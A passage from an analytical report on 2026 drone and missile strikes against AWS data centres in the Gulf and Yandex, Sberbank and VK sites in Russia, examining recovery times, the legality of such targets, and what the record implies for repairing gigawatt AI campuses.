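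Heavier damage to equipment is one possible reason. Crews at Abqaiq could weld patches over punctured tanks and switch on idle towers. Burnt servers have to be replaced, and soaked ones are too unreliable for data such as bank records. Amazon's mention of replacing infrastructure suggests that the losses were serious, although it has not said whether it means servers, transformers, cooling plant or whole buildings.

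Damage alone does not explain the slow recovery in Bahrain well. According to early accounts, the first site there had only a local power problem, which should have been the quickest of the three to repair. But when a second zone failed in April, the whole region went down, which the design should have prevented if the first zone had been working again. Either the first site was in much worse condition than the notices suggested, or something else delayed the repair for a month.

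The war is an obvious possible explanation. Aramco had months without another attack, whereas the second Bahrain zone failed about a month after the first. Occasional strikes continued after the April ceasefire. The owner of a threatened oil plant has little choice about where to put a new separator, since it is useful only next to the pipelines. Amazon can install a new server in any of its regions, so it has good reason to choose a safer one. It had especially good reason in 2026, when customers everywhere wanted more computing power than cloud companies could supply.

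Getting people and parts to the sites also took time. In March AWS said it had to coordinate with the local authorities and check on the safety of its staff before it could restore service. EnterpriseAM reports that heavy construction worldwide and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have delayed Gulf data centres. But ADNOC Gas had restored 85% of the Habshan gas plant in the UAE by August. Construction of AI projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued across the Gulf, and Watters said that Oracle had opened a couple of data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in six months. Supply problems can explain why a repair in the UAE is slow, but hardly why it has no announced end date. They may matter more in Bahrain, an island whose ports all lie inside the strait.

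Amazon was also under less pressure to hurry than Aramco. Half of Saudi Arabia's crude passed through Abqaiq, while the two Gulf regions are a small part of AWS's worldwide network. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew by 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate in nearly five years, to an annual rate of $184 billion. Most customers had moved to other AWS regions, and much of the revenue probably moved with them. The company does have reasons to return. Oracle calls the Middle East its fastest-growing market within Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and customers bound by data residency rules can switch to a rival with a working site in the country. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in April that he was still "extremely bullish" about the region.

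The published evidence is not enough to separate these causes, because all four were present in both regions from March onwards and each makes the others worse. The risk of another strike, for example, matters more to an owner that can easily put its servers elsewhere. Amazon says it is replacing equipment in the UAE but has promised only an update on Bahrain, and that difference could reflect the second strike, the supply routes or the smaller market. Most likely, fire, water and the power cut explain the first weeks of disruption, and after the summer the pace of recovery depended mainly on how willing Amazon was to put new equipment within Iran's reach. A detailed damage report would test this, but Amazon has little reason to publish one.

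### What Iran said it was attacking

The Revolutionary Guards, who run Iran's missile and drone programmes, claimed responsibility in March. They said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor who runs Zephr.xyz, doubted that the Guards had hit anything sensitive. He told the news site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, two of its higher security grades for cloud data, stays in facilities inside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, he acknowledged that contractors' data and "non-operational data" might have been affected.

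The Guards' explanation does not fit the physical evidence neatly. They gave a specific reason only for striking the Bahrain site, which is the one the drone missed. They may have aimed at the data centre and hit somewhere nearby, or they may have aimed at something else and said the data centre was the target after Amazon announced the damage.

The UAE hits are unlikely to have been accidents, because they struck two separate sites. An accident was possible there too, since debris was falling over the country's cities that weekend and Amazon first described what hit it as "objects". About 35 drones had come down in the UAE by then. If they fell at random over 2,000 square kilometres of built-up land, and Amazon's buildings and grounds covered half a square kilometre of it, the chance of two or more hits would be about 1 in 26,000. Both areas are guesses, and drones do not fall at random.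 Any aimed at a neighbouring target would make accidental hits more likely, but the chance would have to be several hundred times higher before coincidence looked like a reasonable explanation.

The evidence of intent is better for the April strike. A day earlier, the Guards threatened American companies in the Middle East, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Bahrain's interior ministry then reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, and the Financial Times identified the damaged business as Amazon's, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes drones, while Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes a cruise missile strike "months later", after which Iranian state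 media called the site destroyed. Amazon's September notices mention no new damage in Bahrain after April, so the missile report could be a garbled account of the April attack or refer to a separate hit on a region that was already offline.

Iran's stated reasons have become broader since March. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology firms and G42, the Emirati company building the UAE's largest AI campus. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding invasions. The first justification was about what one building contained, while Ghalibaf's would cover almost any data centre that an American company uses in the Gulf.

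Whether such a site is a lawful target depends on its use at the time. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty whose test most lawyers treat as binding on all states, allows attacks only on objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, an object that normally serves civilians counts as civilian. A data centre that runs military software can meet the test even if most of its customers are banks. The attacker must then also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions to limit that harm. The United States reads the test more broadly than most countries and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that a commercial data centre is off limits. Lawyers also disagree about whether deleted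 data counts as damage to an object, but fire and water damaged physical equipment here too. On the public record, Iran's case is weak because it has not shown that the Bahrain site did important military work, and the reason it gave in March did not cover the two UAE sites, which were the ones its drones hit directly.

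## October 2026: Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, between 8 and 11 October 2026. Yandex runs the search engine, maps, taxis, food delivery and payment app that many Russians use every day, and it rents computing power to other companies through Yandex Cloud. Six weeks after the first strike, it told its cloud customers that the platform was working normally, whereas Amazon's regions in the UAE and Bahrain were still largely offline after six months. Yandex moved the work to other sites, some of them new, instead of waiting to repair its buildings, and accepted the loss of about 3% of its cloud customers' data.

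### Five sites in eleven days

President Zelensky did not claim the first strike outright. He said the same day that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Since 23 September, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

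The week after the Yandex strikes, drones hit data centres belonging to the state-owned bank Sberbank and to VK, the owner of the social network VKontakte. The table lists what each strike stopped. The sizes of the Yandex sites come from Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* (2026), except for Kaluga's, which comes from The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The Insider's article also describes the state of the cloud after the third strike. Kommersant's *Беспилотники добрались до серверов* (2026) covers the Sberbank site, and Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) covers VK's.

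| Site | October 2026 | Size | What stopped | What kept running | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8th | About 12 MW | The whole site, after a fire | Other cloud zones; Yandex's main consumer services, by its own account | Tatar-inform, The Free Press Journal |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9th | 63 MW design, 49 MW connected | Several modules | The rest of the site | The Insider, Tatar-inform |
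| Yandex, Vladimir | 11th | About 40 MW | The whole site | Part of the cloud's capacity at other sites | Tatar-inform, The Insider |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14th | Up to 82 MW when finished | Not disclosed | All the bank's services, by its own account | Kommersant |
| VK, near St Petersburg | 18th | More than 20,000 servers, according to the drones' maker | Not disclosed | All services according to VK, though users reported faults | Mediasat |

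Yandex Cloud recorded a power fault at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, from about 1.31 a.m., according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Despite the headline, the Kaluga data centre is larger. Yandex advised cloud customers to use other zones, but many evidently could not do so at once. The property site Cian, the Russian Railways website and several news agencies had problems, and one outage tracker logged 58,268 complaints in a day. The data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies the defence industry, so the first strike alone left some doubt about the intended target, but the next two strikes removed most of it.

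Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, was Yandex's biggest data centre. Yandex began building it in 2022 and opened the first phase in December 2023. The site was designed for more than 3,800 server racks and 63 MW, about a sixteenth of the power of a gigawatt AI campus. In October 2024 the grid operator reported a connection of up to 49 MW, which is probably closer to what the site could draw when it was attacked, unless Yandex had since enlarged the connection. Yandex described the modules it lost as "completely disabled", according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026), but it did not say how many there were, so the strike could have taken out 10 MW or 40 MW. The division into modules helped, because part of Kaluga survived, while Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely.

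The Vladimir strike did the most visible harm. Users of Yandex Pay could not transfer or withdraw money, taxi drivers could not cash out their earnings, and The Insider found disruption in at least six countries. Russia's agricultural watchdog put two federal systems, one for veterinary checks and one for tracking pesticides, into emergency mode. It blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region, so grid damage may have contributed to the disruption.

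Sberbank was still building its data centre at Balakovo, on the Volga, though some blocks were already in use. It also has two older data centres in and around Moscow, according to CNews. The bank's statement that all its systems kept working is therefore credible, but it is little evidence of how the bank would cope with losing a site it depended on. The raid killed a woman in the town and damaged several houses.

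VK's statement that its services were available as usual is harder to accept in full. Downdetector recorded about 6,600 complaints in 24 hours, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured VK's network connectivity at 56% of its normal level. Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* points out that a damaged substation nearby may explain some of this. About 20,000 residents lost power that night. Firepoint, which made the drones, claimed serious damage. The Institute for the Study of War also judged the damage significant, according to UNN's *The attack on St. Petersburg on October 18 was the largest* (2026). VK has three other data centres, so the most likely explanation is that it lost part of its capacity and the other sites carried most of the load.

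Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down 1,015 drones that night. Even if the number is accurate, enough drones got through to hit a data centre, an oil terminal and a warehouse in and around one city.

### Why the third loss was worse

On 9 October, after the second strike, Anton Salov, who runs an association of Russian cloud providers, told Kommersant's radio station that losing one zone was not critical because software keeps spare copies elsewhere, but that two zones were now affected. Oleg Izumrudov, the head of a consortium of data-storage developers, was more confident. He told the station that 80% of the equipment could go offline without any loss of data, except for records not yet copied to another site, and that all digital services would remain available. Two nights later, Yandex lost its data centre in Vladimir and many services became unavailable.

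A simplified example shows why each further loss does more damage than the last. Suppose a company spreads its work evenly across five equal data centres and keeps copies of every file at two or three of them, chosen at random.

| Sites lost | Load on each surviving site | Highest normal use that leaves enough room | Files with no copy left, if it keeps two | Files with no copy left, if it keeps three |
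|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times normal | 80% | None | None |
| 2 | 1.67 times normal | 60% | 10% | None |
| 3 | 2.5 times normal | 40% | 30% | 10% |

A company that normally uses 60% of its servers still has spare capacity after losing one site. It has none after losing two, and after losing three it must drop a third of its work. If it keeps three copies of each file, every file stays reachable until the third site fails, when a tenth of the files become unreachable.

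Yandex's sites differ in capacity, and Kaluga kept part of its own, so the real numbers were different. But the order of the strikes strengthened the pattern, because the first took out 12 MW and the third about 40 MW. Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service, keeps copies of each file at different sites and can open a file as long as it can reach one copy, its chief engineer explained in December. After the strikes some users could not open their photos, which suggests that every copy of those photos was at a site that had stopped.

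The cloud was also less spread out than a list of its zones suggests. According to The Insider, the outlet Verstka identified four data centres behind Yandex Cloud and found that Yandex had blurred all of them on its own online maps. Yandex Cloud (2026) reported opening a 40 MW zone with 2,800 racks early that year, close enough to an existing zone for signals to pass between them in under a millisecond. The new zone had its own power supply and network, but these give little protection against a raid that hits the area.

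### Soot and the three supercomputers

Yandex trains its AI models, including YandexGPT, on three supercomputers, all at sites that the drone strikes shut down. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. The two at Sasovo have 1,592 and 1,096 Nvidia A100 accelerators, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷。約2,700基のGPUを擁する施設も停止* (2026). Together they have about half a per cent of the accelerators that a gigawatt campus would hold, and the A100 was already several years old. But sanctions prevent Yandex from buying newer Nvidia chips legally, so it would struggle to replace even these.

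Yandex said nothing about the strikes for more than two weeks. On 15 October, Meduza published *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article by the Russian science publication T-invariant, which had interviewed four computing specialists. All four were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They based this on how Yandex cools its servers.

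Yandex uses direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air, filter it and blow it past the server racks all year. This saves a great deal of electricity. Power usage effectiveness is the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* gives a figure of 1.1, 27% below the world average, which implies an average of about 1.5. For every 10 MW of servers, Yandex uses about 1 MW for cooling and other overheads, while a typical operator uses about 5 MW.

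The drawback, the specialists argued, is that the fans bring in smoke when part of the site is on fire. Filters stop some of the soot, and the rest settles on the circuit boards. Carbon conducts electricity, and the tracks on a modern board are so close together that a few particles can short-circuit them. Gases from the fire can also corrode the metal. The specialists said a server can therefore fail without any flame reaching it, and that cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing ruined accelerators could take years. They thought liquid cooling gives better protection but doubted that Yandex had converted all its halls. The company announced in the summer that it was adding liquid cooling through sidecars, extra racks that pass the heat from the liquid to the air in the hall. A hall with sidecars would still take in outside air.

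On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the company said they would return to work "once brought back online", so they were not yet running. CNews reported that Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

Neither side has published evidence from the machines. The specialists had not seen them and were describing what a fire can do to an air-cooled hall. Tom's Hardware also judged the machines unlikely to have survived, but only from the size of the fire. Yandex is the only party known to have had access to the equipment, and it had an obvious interest in reporting good news, since it withdrew its financial forecasts three days later.

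Several things make Yandex's claim more believable than that interest suggests. Yandex admitted losing modules at Kaluga, and in November it admitted "critical damage to equipment" that had destroyed customers' data. A company trying to hide its losses would probably have hidden those first. Assuming the usual eight accelerators per server, the two supercomputers at Sasovo fill about 340 of the site's tens of thousands of servers, so a fire could easily have missed them. The first fault that Yandex recorded at Sasovo was also in the power supply. Soot cannot short-circuit a server that has no power, and without power the fans stop drawing in smoke, although batteries and generators may have kept some fans running.

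The move is weak evidence, because a company might also move sooty racks elsewhere for cleaning. The word "unharmed" could cover machines that needed some cleaning first. The claim is probably true in the sense that most of the accelerators will run again, and the specialists were probably right that smoke threatens a hall cooled in this way. New training results from the three machines would largely settle the question of damage. Their places in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers would not help, because the June 2026 list still used their 2021 scores.

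The dispute made little difference to people who only use Yandex's AI. YandexGPT and the assistant Alice AI were answering requests again by 14 October, six days after the first strike, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Yandex could run copies of the models on whatever servers were still working, but it had to ration their use. Batch processing was still off, customers could not run models on dedicated hardware, and one type of search request worked only between midnight and 6 a.m. Yandex's training machines were still idle at the end of the month.

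### How the services came back

Yandex described the recovery in a live broadcast on 2 December, and Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported the main points. The table combines those points with the company's earlier announcements. Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) gave the figures for lost data, and Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026) reported the withdrawn forecasts.

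| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 0 | Sasovo stops | Kommersant |
| 9 October | 1 | Kaluga loses modules; Yandex arranges to move customers to three rival clouds | Kommersant |
| 11 October | 3 | Vladimir stops | Kommersant |
| 14 October | 6 | Most AI services answer requests again | Klerk.ru |
| 23 October | 15 | Key cloud services return | Kommersant |
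| 29 October | 21 | Key functions of every Yandex service are available; the company withdraws its forecasts | Vedomosti, Meduza |
| 10 November | 33 | Customers can reach 97.16% of cloud data; Yandex says the other 2.84% is gone | Prime |
| 19 November | 42 | Yandex Cloud declares normal operation | Kommersant |
| 30 November | 53 | Users can reach 99.99% of the data on Yandex Disk | Vedomosti |

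Almost all of this information comes from Yandex, much as the account of Abqaiq's recovery came mainly from Aramco. "Key functions" is also a generous measure, since a payment app that can send money but cannot show past transactions would meet it. The declaration of 19 November is stronger evidence, because Yandex's service guarantees to cloud customers applied again in full from that day, which gave the company a financial reason not to make it too early.

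Engineers restored payments and transfers first, then credit products and transaction history. Until the taxi service's computers were restored, drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message. Yandex has since prepared three ways of running the taxis, depending on how much computing power it has. In the worst case, it concentrates on finding a driver and passing on the order.

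Restoring the files on Yandex Disk took weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of storage drives and then rebuild some damaged files from fragments. By 30 November the company had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

Konstantin Kramlikh, an engineering manager at Yandex Cloud, said the company opened a new zone in 13 days, which normally takes months. The site started up on 23 October, so work probably began around the 10th, before the Vladimir strike. Customers could then reach 90.47% of their data, according to *Yandex Cloud запустил новую площадку и восстановил доступ к 90,47% данных* (2026). In November Yandex announced another zone at an undisclosed location, initially with a limited range of services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

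### The 2.84%

Yandex said it could not recover some data because the equipment was critically damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform. It said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Before the strikes, customers had to switch on backups themselves. Yandex now switches them on by default for new virtual machines and advises customers to keep at least one copy elsewhere.

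The sources differ on what the percentage measures. Prime quotes the company as saying it is a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. Those could be very different amounts. The figure also does not show how many customers lost data, because some customers store far more than others. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026), the company has not disclosed how many of them lost data or at which sites.

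Yandex's own products fared much better than its customers' data. The company routinely stored Disk files at several sites, but it let cloud customers decide whether to pay for a second copy, and some did not. After the strikes Yandex also changed its terms so that it is no longer liable for service outages or lost data, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). Customers therefore bear more of the risk than before, though with better default settings.

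### Moving the work or mending the building

The data centres were expected to take longer to restore than the services. On the day of the first strike, Yandex could not say whether it would be able to restore the equipment at Sasovo, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). An industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and other companies thought it nearly impossible to buy servers in quantity before the end of the year. CNews gave a similar estimate for restoring the sites, including setting up the new equipment, provided there were no further attacks.

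With delivery taking that long, full repair could hardly be finished before the spring of 2027, but Yandex Cloud restored its output in 42 days. Yandex could put its customers' data on drives in another building and move three supercomputers elsewhere, whereas an oil plant has to recover mostly on site.

This only works if other data centres have room for the work. The three Yandex sites had a combined design capacity of about 115 MW, roughly 6% of the 1.8 GW that URBC gives for all of Russia's data centres, and Kaluga was only partly out of action. The rest of the industry could absorb that share, provided it was not already full. Yandex turned to three competitors, Selectel, K2 Cloud and VK Cloud. Salov had said that the three had an advantage because their data centres were in Moscow, the best defended place in Russia, but nine days after Yandex turned to them, drones hit a VK site near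 St Petersburg. On 2 November President Putin ordered commercial data centres to keep 10% of their capacity in reserve for essential websites, which on paper is more than the three Yandex sites could use.

It also helped that the strikes on Yandex stopped. Vedomosti lists no attack on Yandex's data centres after 11 October, so the company's engineers, unlike Russia's refiners in 2026, could work undisturbed for weeks, as Aramco's did in 2019.

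Amazon could offer its Gulf customers other regions within days, so it had little reason to hurry back to Bahrain. Most of Yandex's users are in Russia, so it had to rebuild within reach of the same drones or lose those users. It could also deliver equipment to the site by road. These differences probably explain much of why Yandex rebuilt faster than Amazon.

The strikes cost Yandex money, though it is hard to tell how much. It waived cloud fees for all of October. On 29 October it withdrew its 2026 forecast of about 20% revenue growth and adjusted earnings of about 350 billion roubles (about $4 billion), citing the attacks. The attacks were a real reason to withdraw the forecast, but the growth target already looked difficult before them. Revenue had risen by 16% in the first nine months of the year and by only 12% in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti. To reach 20% for the year,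 Yandex would have needed growth of around 30% in the fourth quarter, assuming that its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about the same as in the third.

In June Yandex had announced a plan to build campuses of several data centres that would share power lines and other infrastructure, with up to 180 MW in one place, three times the capacity of its Kaluga data centre. ServerNews reported that the aim was to cut costs and build faster. In its results on 29 October the company told investors that it was moving to a "more distributed" way of running its infrastructure, and by mid-November it had opened new cloud zones in two successive months.

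## What the strike record implies for a gigawatt AI campus

No published report describes a drone or missile strike on a gigawatt AI campus. The closest case is a threat against Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi, which Iran's armed forces called a potential target in an April 2026 video. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, mentions the threat but no damage. Stokel-Walker, who wrote after the October strikes in Russia, lists no gigawatt campus among the data centres hit in 2026.

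The Yandex data centres that drones hit were much smaller than a gigawatt campus. Yandex designed Kaluga for 63 MW, about a sixteenth of a gigawatt, and its three damaged data centres together for about 115 MW. Published accounts give no size for the Amazon sites. The record of strikes on data centres is also very short. In August, Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) noted that very few drone incidents at data centres had become public, and most of the strikes on Russian and Ukrainian sites came after that. Any conclusion about a gigawatt campus therefore relies heavily on evidence from oil and gas plants, which differ from a campus in ways that affect repair.

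### Refinery, cloud region and campus

The last column of the table gives the direction in which each feature would push a campus's recovery, compared with a refinery's.

| Feature | Refinery | Cloud region | Gigawatt AI campus | Effect on a campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare units | About 18% of Russian capacity before the 2025 strikes | Enough for one lost zone, if operators plan for it | Few, because idle accelerators are expensive | Slower |
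| Interchangeable modules | Some parallel distillation units; many later units have no twin | Many similar servers | Many similar halls | Faster |
| Shared power and cooling | Power, steam and cooling water serve the whole plant | Separate for each zone | Varies by design | Slower where many halls share it |
| Flammable stock | Crude oil and fuel in large tanks | Diesel and batteries | Diesel and batteries, sometimes a gas supply | Faster |
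| Sensitivity to smoke and water | Low | High | High | Slower |
| Value per square metre | Moderate | High | Very high | Slower, because a fire of the same size ruins more |
| Custom parts | Many in the complex units | Few in the servers | Few in the servers, more in the power supply | Faster for servers, slower for some power equipment |
| Other sites able to take over | Yes, while they have idle units | Yes, if they hold the data | Often for serving, rarely for a large training run | Faster for serving, slower for training |

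Idle equipment explained much of the quick recovery at Abqaiq, which was running at 70% of capacity when the drones struck. A campus owner would struggle to justify such a reserve, because accelerators lose their value within a few years whether or not they run. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion and the owner writes it off over five years, keeping 30% of it idle costs about $8 million a day. Aramco could recover the cost of its spare capacity by selling extra oil when prices were high. AI companies in 2026 had more demand than computing power, so they had no quiet periods in which to hold capacity back.

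The campus's main advantage is that its halls resemble one another. Work from a burnt hall can run in any hall with the same kind of accelerator, whereas a refinery that loses its only cracking unit has no substitute. How much this helps depends on what the halls share. Yandex lost several modules at Kaluga and kept the rest running, but its data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely. The company has not explained the difference, which could be due to shared power, smoke or a deliberate shutdown.

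A data centre also has far less to burn. Its fuel is mostly generator diesel, along with batteries and the plastic in cables and racks. On-site power generation adds a gas supply but is still uncommon. Developers have proposed 70 GW of it at data centres and were building only 5.6 GW, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary by currentclimatedp of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report.

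A small fire can still do more harm in a server hall than in a tank farm, because smoke and firefighters' water damage electronics that the flames never reach. A Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost on 23 September. Oleksandr Olshansky, who runs the company, told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone. Liquid-cooled halls should take in less soot than Yandex's air-cooled ones, but nobody has published an account of how a fire affected one.

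A campus's high value per square metre makes the same problem more expensive. If a gigawatt campus costs $50 billion and has twenty 50 MW halls, each hall and its share of the supporting equipment is worth $2.5 billion. A fire that ruined 1% of that would destroy $25 million of equipment, more than twice the average direct damage from an attack on a Russian energy facility in 2025.

Whether other sites can take over depends on scale as well as planning. MiroHost lost its whole Kyiv building, but the strike affected only about one client in twenty because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Olshansky said this in effect meant doubling its computing power. A hosting company of that size can find room in neighbouring countries, but a gigawatt is much harder to place. Other companies could take on much of the work of Yandex's three sites, which amounted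 to about 6% of Russia's data-centre capacity, whereas a single gigawatt would be more than half of that capacity.

### How long replacement equipment takes

Large transformers, switchgear (which directs power and cuts off faults), gas turbines, cooling equipment and accelerators were all hard to buy in 2026.

Estimated lead times for large transformers range from two to five years. *The IEA Weighs in* gives two to three years. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported in November that an order can take more than three. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites PwC analysts who estimate up to four years for high-capacity units, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (2026) gives three to five years for the largest.

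Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026), which the construction consultancy publishes in a separate edition for each region, is the best source for most of the other equipment. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* is an undated article on the same market. Weeks are converted to months in the table.

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 2 to 5 years | currentclimatedp, Seattle DJC, pv magazine, The Next Web |
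| Medium-voltage switchgear, North America | 7 to 9 months | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, North America | Up to 18 months | McKinsey |
| Large generators, Gulf and Asia-Pacific | 20 to 21 months | Linesight |
| Large generators, Americas | 23 to 24 months | Linesight |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | currentclimatedp |
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers, worldwide | 5 to 10 months | Linesight |
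| Accelerators | No published figure; 1 to 2 years for the high-end memory they use | currentclimatedp |

The two switchgear figures differ partly because McKinsey gives the longest waits and Linesight the usual ones. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes a survey from the second quarter of 2025 that put the average wait at 44 weeks, or ten months, which is closer to Linesight's figure. But The Next Web reports that some suppliers have already committed their switchgear output through 2028, so a buyer without an existing relationship with a supplier could wait much longer. McKinsey's figure of only 50 weeks for transformers must refer to the smaller units inside a site.

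Gas turbines are getting scarcer. In the spring, GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, expected at least 110 GW of orders and reservations by the end of the year. By late October it expected at least 130 GW under contract, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

Nobody seems to publish a waiting time for accelerators, and the memory figure is only a rough stand-in, because a chip maker buys memory long before it ships the finished product. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing have tightened since its last report. Replacing a tenth of the accelerators in a gigawatt campus would take about 50,000 chips. A large customer could presumably divert a delivery meant for another site, if the maker agreed and the other site did not already need it.

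The same applies to the rest of the table, which lists waiting times for new customers placing new orders. If the owner of a damaged campus is building several others, it can send that campus the transformers and switchgear it already has on order, though this causes a delay elsewhere. Some American buyers have refurbished old transformers to bridge the gap, according to pv magazine. The queues may also be shorter than they look, because buyers sometimes book the same capacity with several suppliers, according to The Next Web. Some brokers told POWER that there is no real shortage, only poor purchasing.

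Eva Gonzalez Isla of the research firm BloombergNEF points out in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that manufacturers often have to build transformers to the design of a single project. A spare from another site may not fit. The brokers, who earn their living by finding equipment, are right that many buyers order badly, but that does not help an owner who needs one particular transformer. In the Gulf, the war adds to the wait. Respondents to a construction survey by S&P Global (2026) said in June that delivery times for pipe, steel and electrical items were lengthening, and suppliers were keeping quotes open for shorter periods because of the conflict. Repairs to refineries and gas plants face the same queues for steel and electrical parts.

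Most of these waits are long compared with those in the oil and gas record. Russian crews often restarted primary distillation within two or three weeks in 2025. Cooling plant and switchgear take five to ten months to arrive, close to the six to eight months the International Energy Agency gives for a refinery's complex units. Lead times for large transformers are in the same range as the three to five years QatarEnergy estimates for its two LNG trains. A damaged hall that needs only cleaning, cabling and servers from stock might be back in service within weeks. One that needs a new power or cooling system would probably take most of a year, unless the owner had spares or could divert equipment from elsewhere.

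### What a training run loses

After a strike, a training run can resume from the newest surviving checkpoint that the engineers can reach. The operator loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time until enough machines are available to continue.

Suppose a $50 billion campus has 500,000 accelerators. A training run uses 200,000 of them, 40% of the campus, for a planned 90 days. Written off over five years, that share of the campus costs about $11 million a day. The system saves a checkpoint on site every three hours and copies one to a distant site once a day. A strike stops the run on day 60.

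| Newest checkpoint that survives | Average work lost | Computing cost of that work |
|---|---|---|
| On the campus | 1.5 hours | $0.7 million |
| At the distant site | 12 hours | $5.5 million |
| None | 60 days | $660 million |

Keeping a copy of a training run at another site costs very little. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 12 terabytes if the system saves 12 bytes for each one, which covers the parameter itself and the running averages that training uses to adjust it. A link of 100 gigabits a second can move that in 16 minutes. Ten petabytes of training data would take more than nine days over the same link, so a company that wants to be able to move a run quickly has to copy the data before a strike. The companies that own gigawatt campuses have good reason to copy both the model and the data, and it would be surprising if any of them kept a run this expensive in one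 place.

Finding the machines is harder. In the example, 30 days of work remain for 200,000 accelerators. If the campus still has power and cooling and only a fifth of the run's accelerators are out of action, engineers can restart on the other 160,000 and finish in about 38 days. If the whole campus is down and another site can free 100,000, the rest takes 60 days, and whatever those accelerators were doing before has to wait. With no comparable site, the run stops until repairs finish. These figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of accelerators. Engineers would have to rearrange the calculation for a different number or type of accelerator, and a slower network between them would reduce speed somewhat.

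Yandex is the only company known to have lost the use of training machines in a strike, and those machines were tiny compared with a gigawatt campus. The company has not said whether a training run was under way or, if so, what happened to it.

### What users lose

Serving is much easier to move, and most users would not notice the extra distance, but the other sites may be full.

Suppose a company has five equal campuses, each 90% busy, with the work split evenly between training and serving, and it loses one campus entirely. The other four have spare capacity equal to 40% of a campus, but the lost serving work needs 45%. Pausing about 3% of the training at those four covers the difference. The company can still serve every user, but it does 22% less training than before.

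A company would presumably cut training to keep serving customers, since customers who get no answers can leave, while a delayed model costs money less directly. Yandex did something similar on a smaller scale in October, when it restored its AI services while its training machines stood idle. This option requires several campuses. A company with all its accelerators on one site could serve nobody after losing it, and would have to rent capacity from rivals who might have none to sell.

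### The cost of downtime

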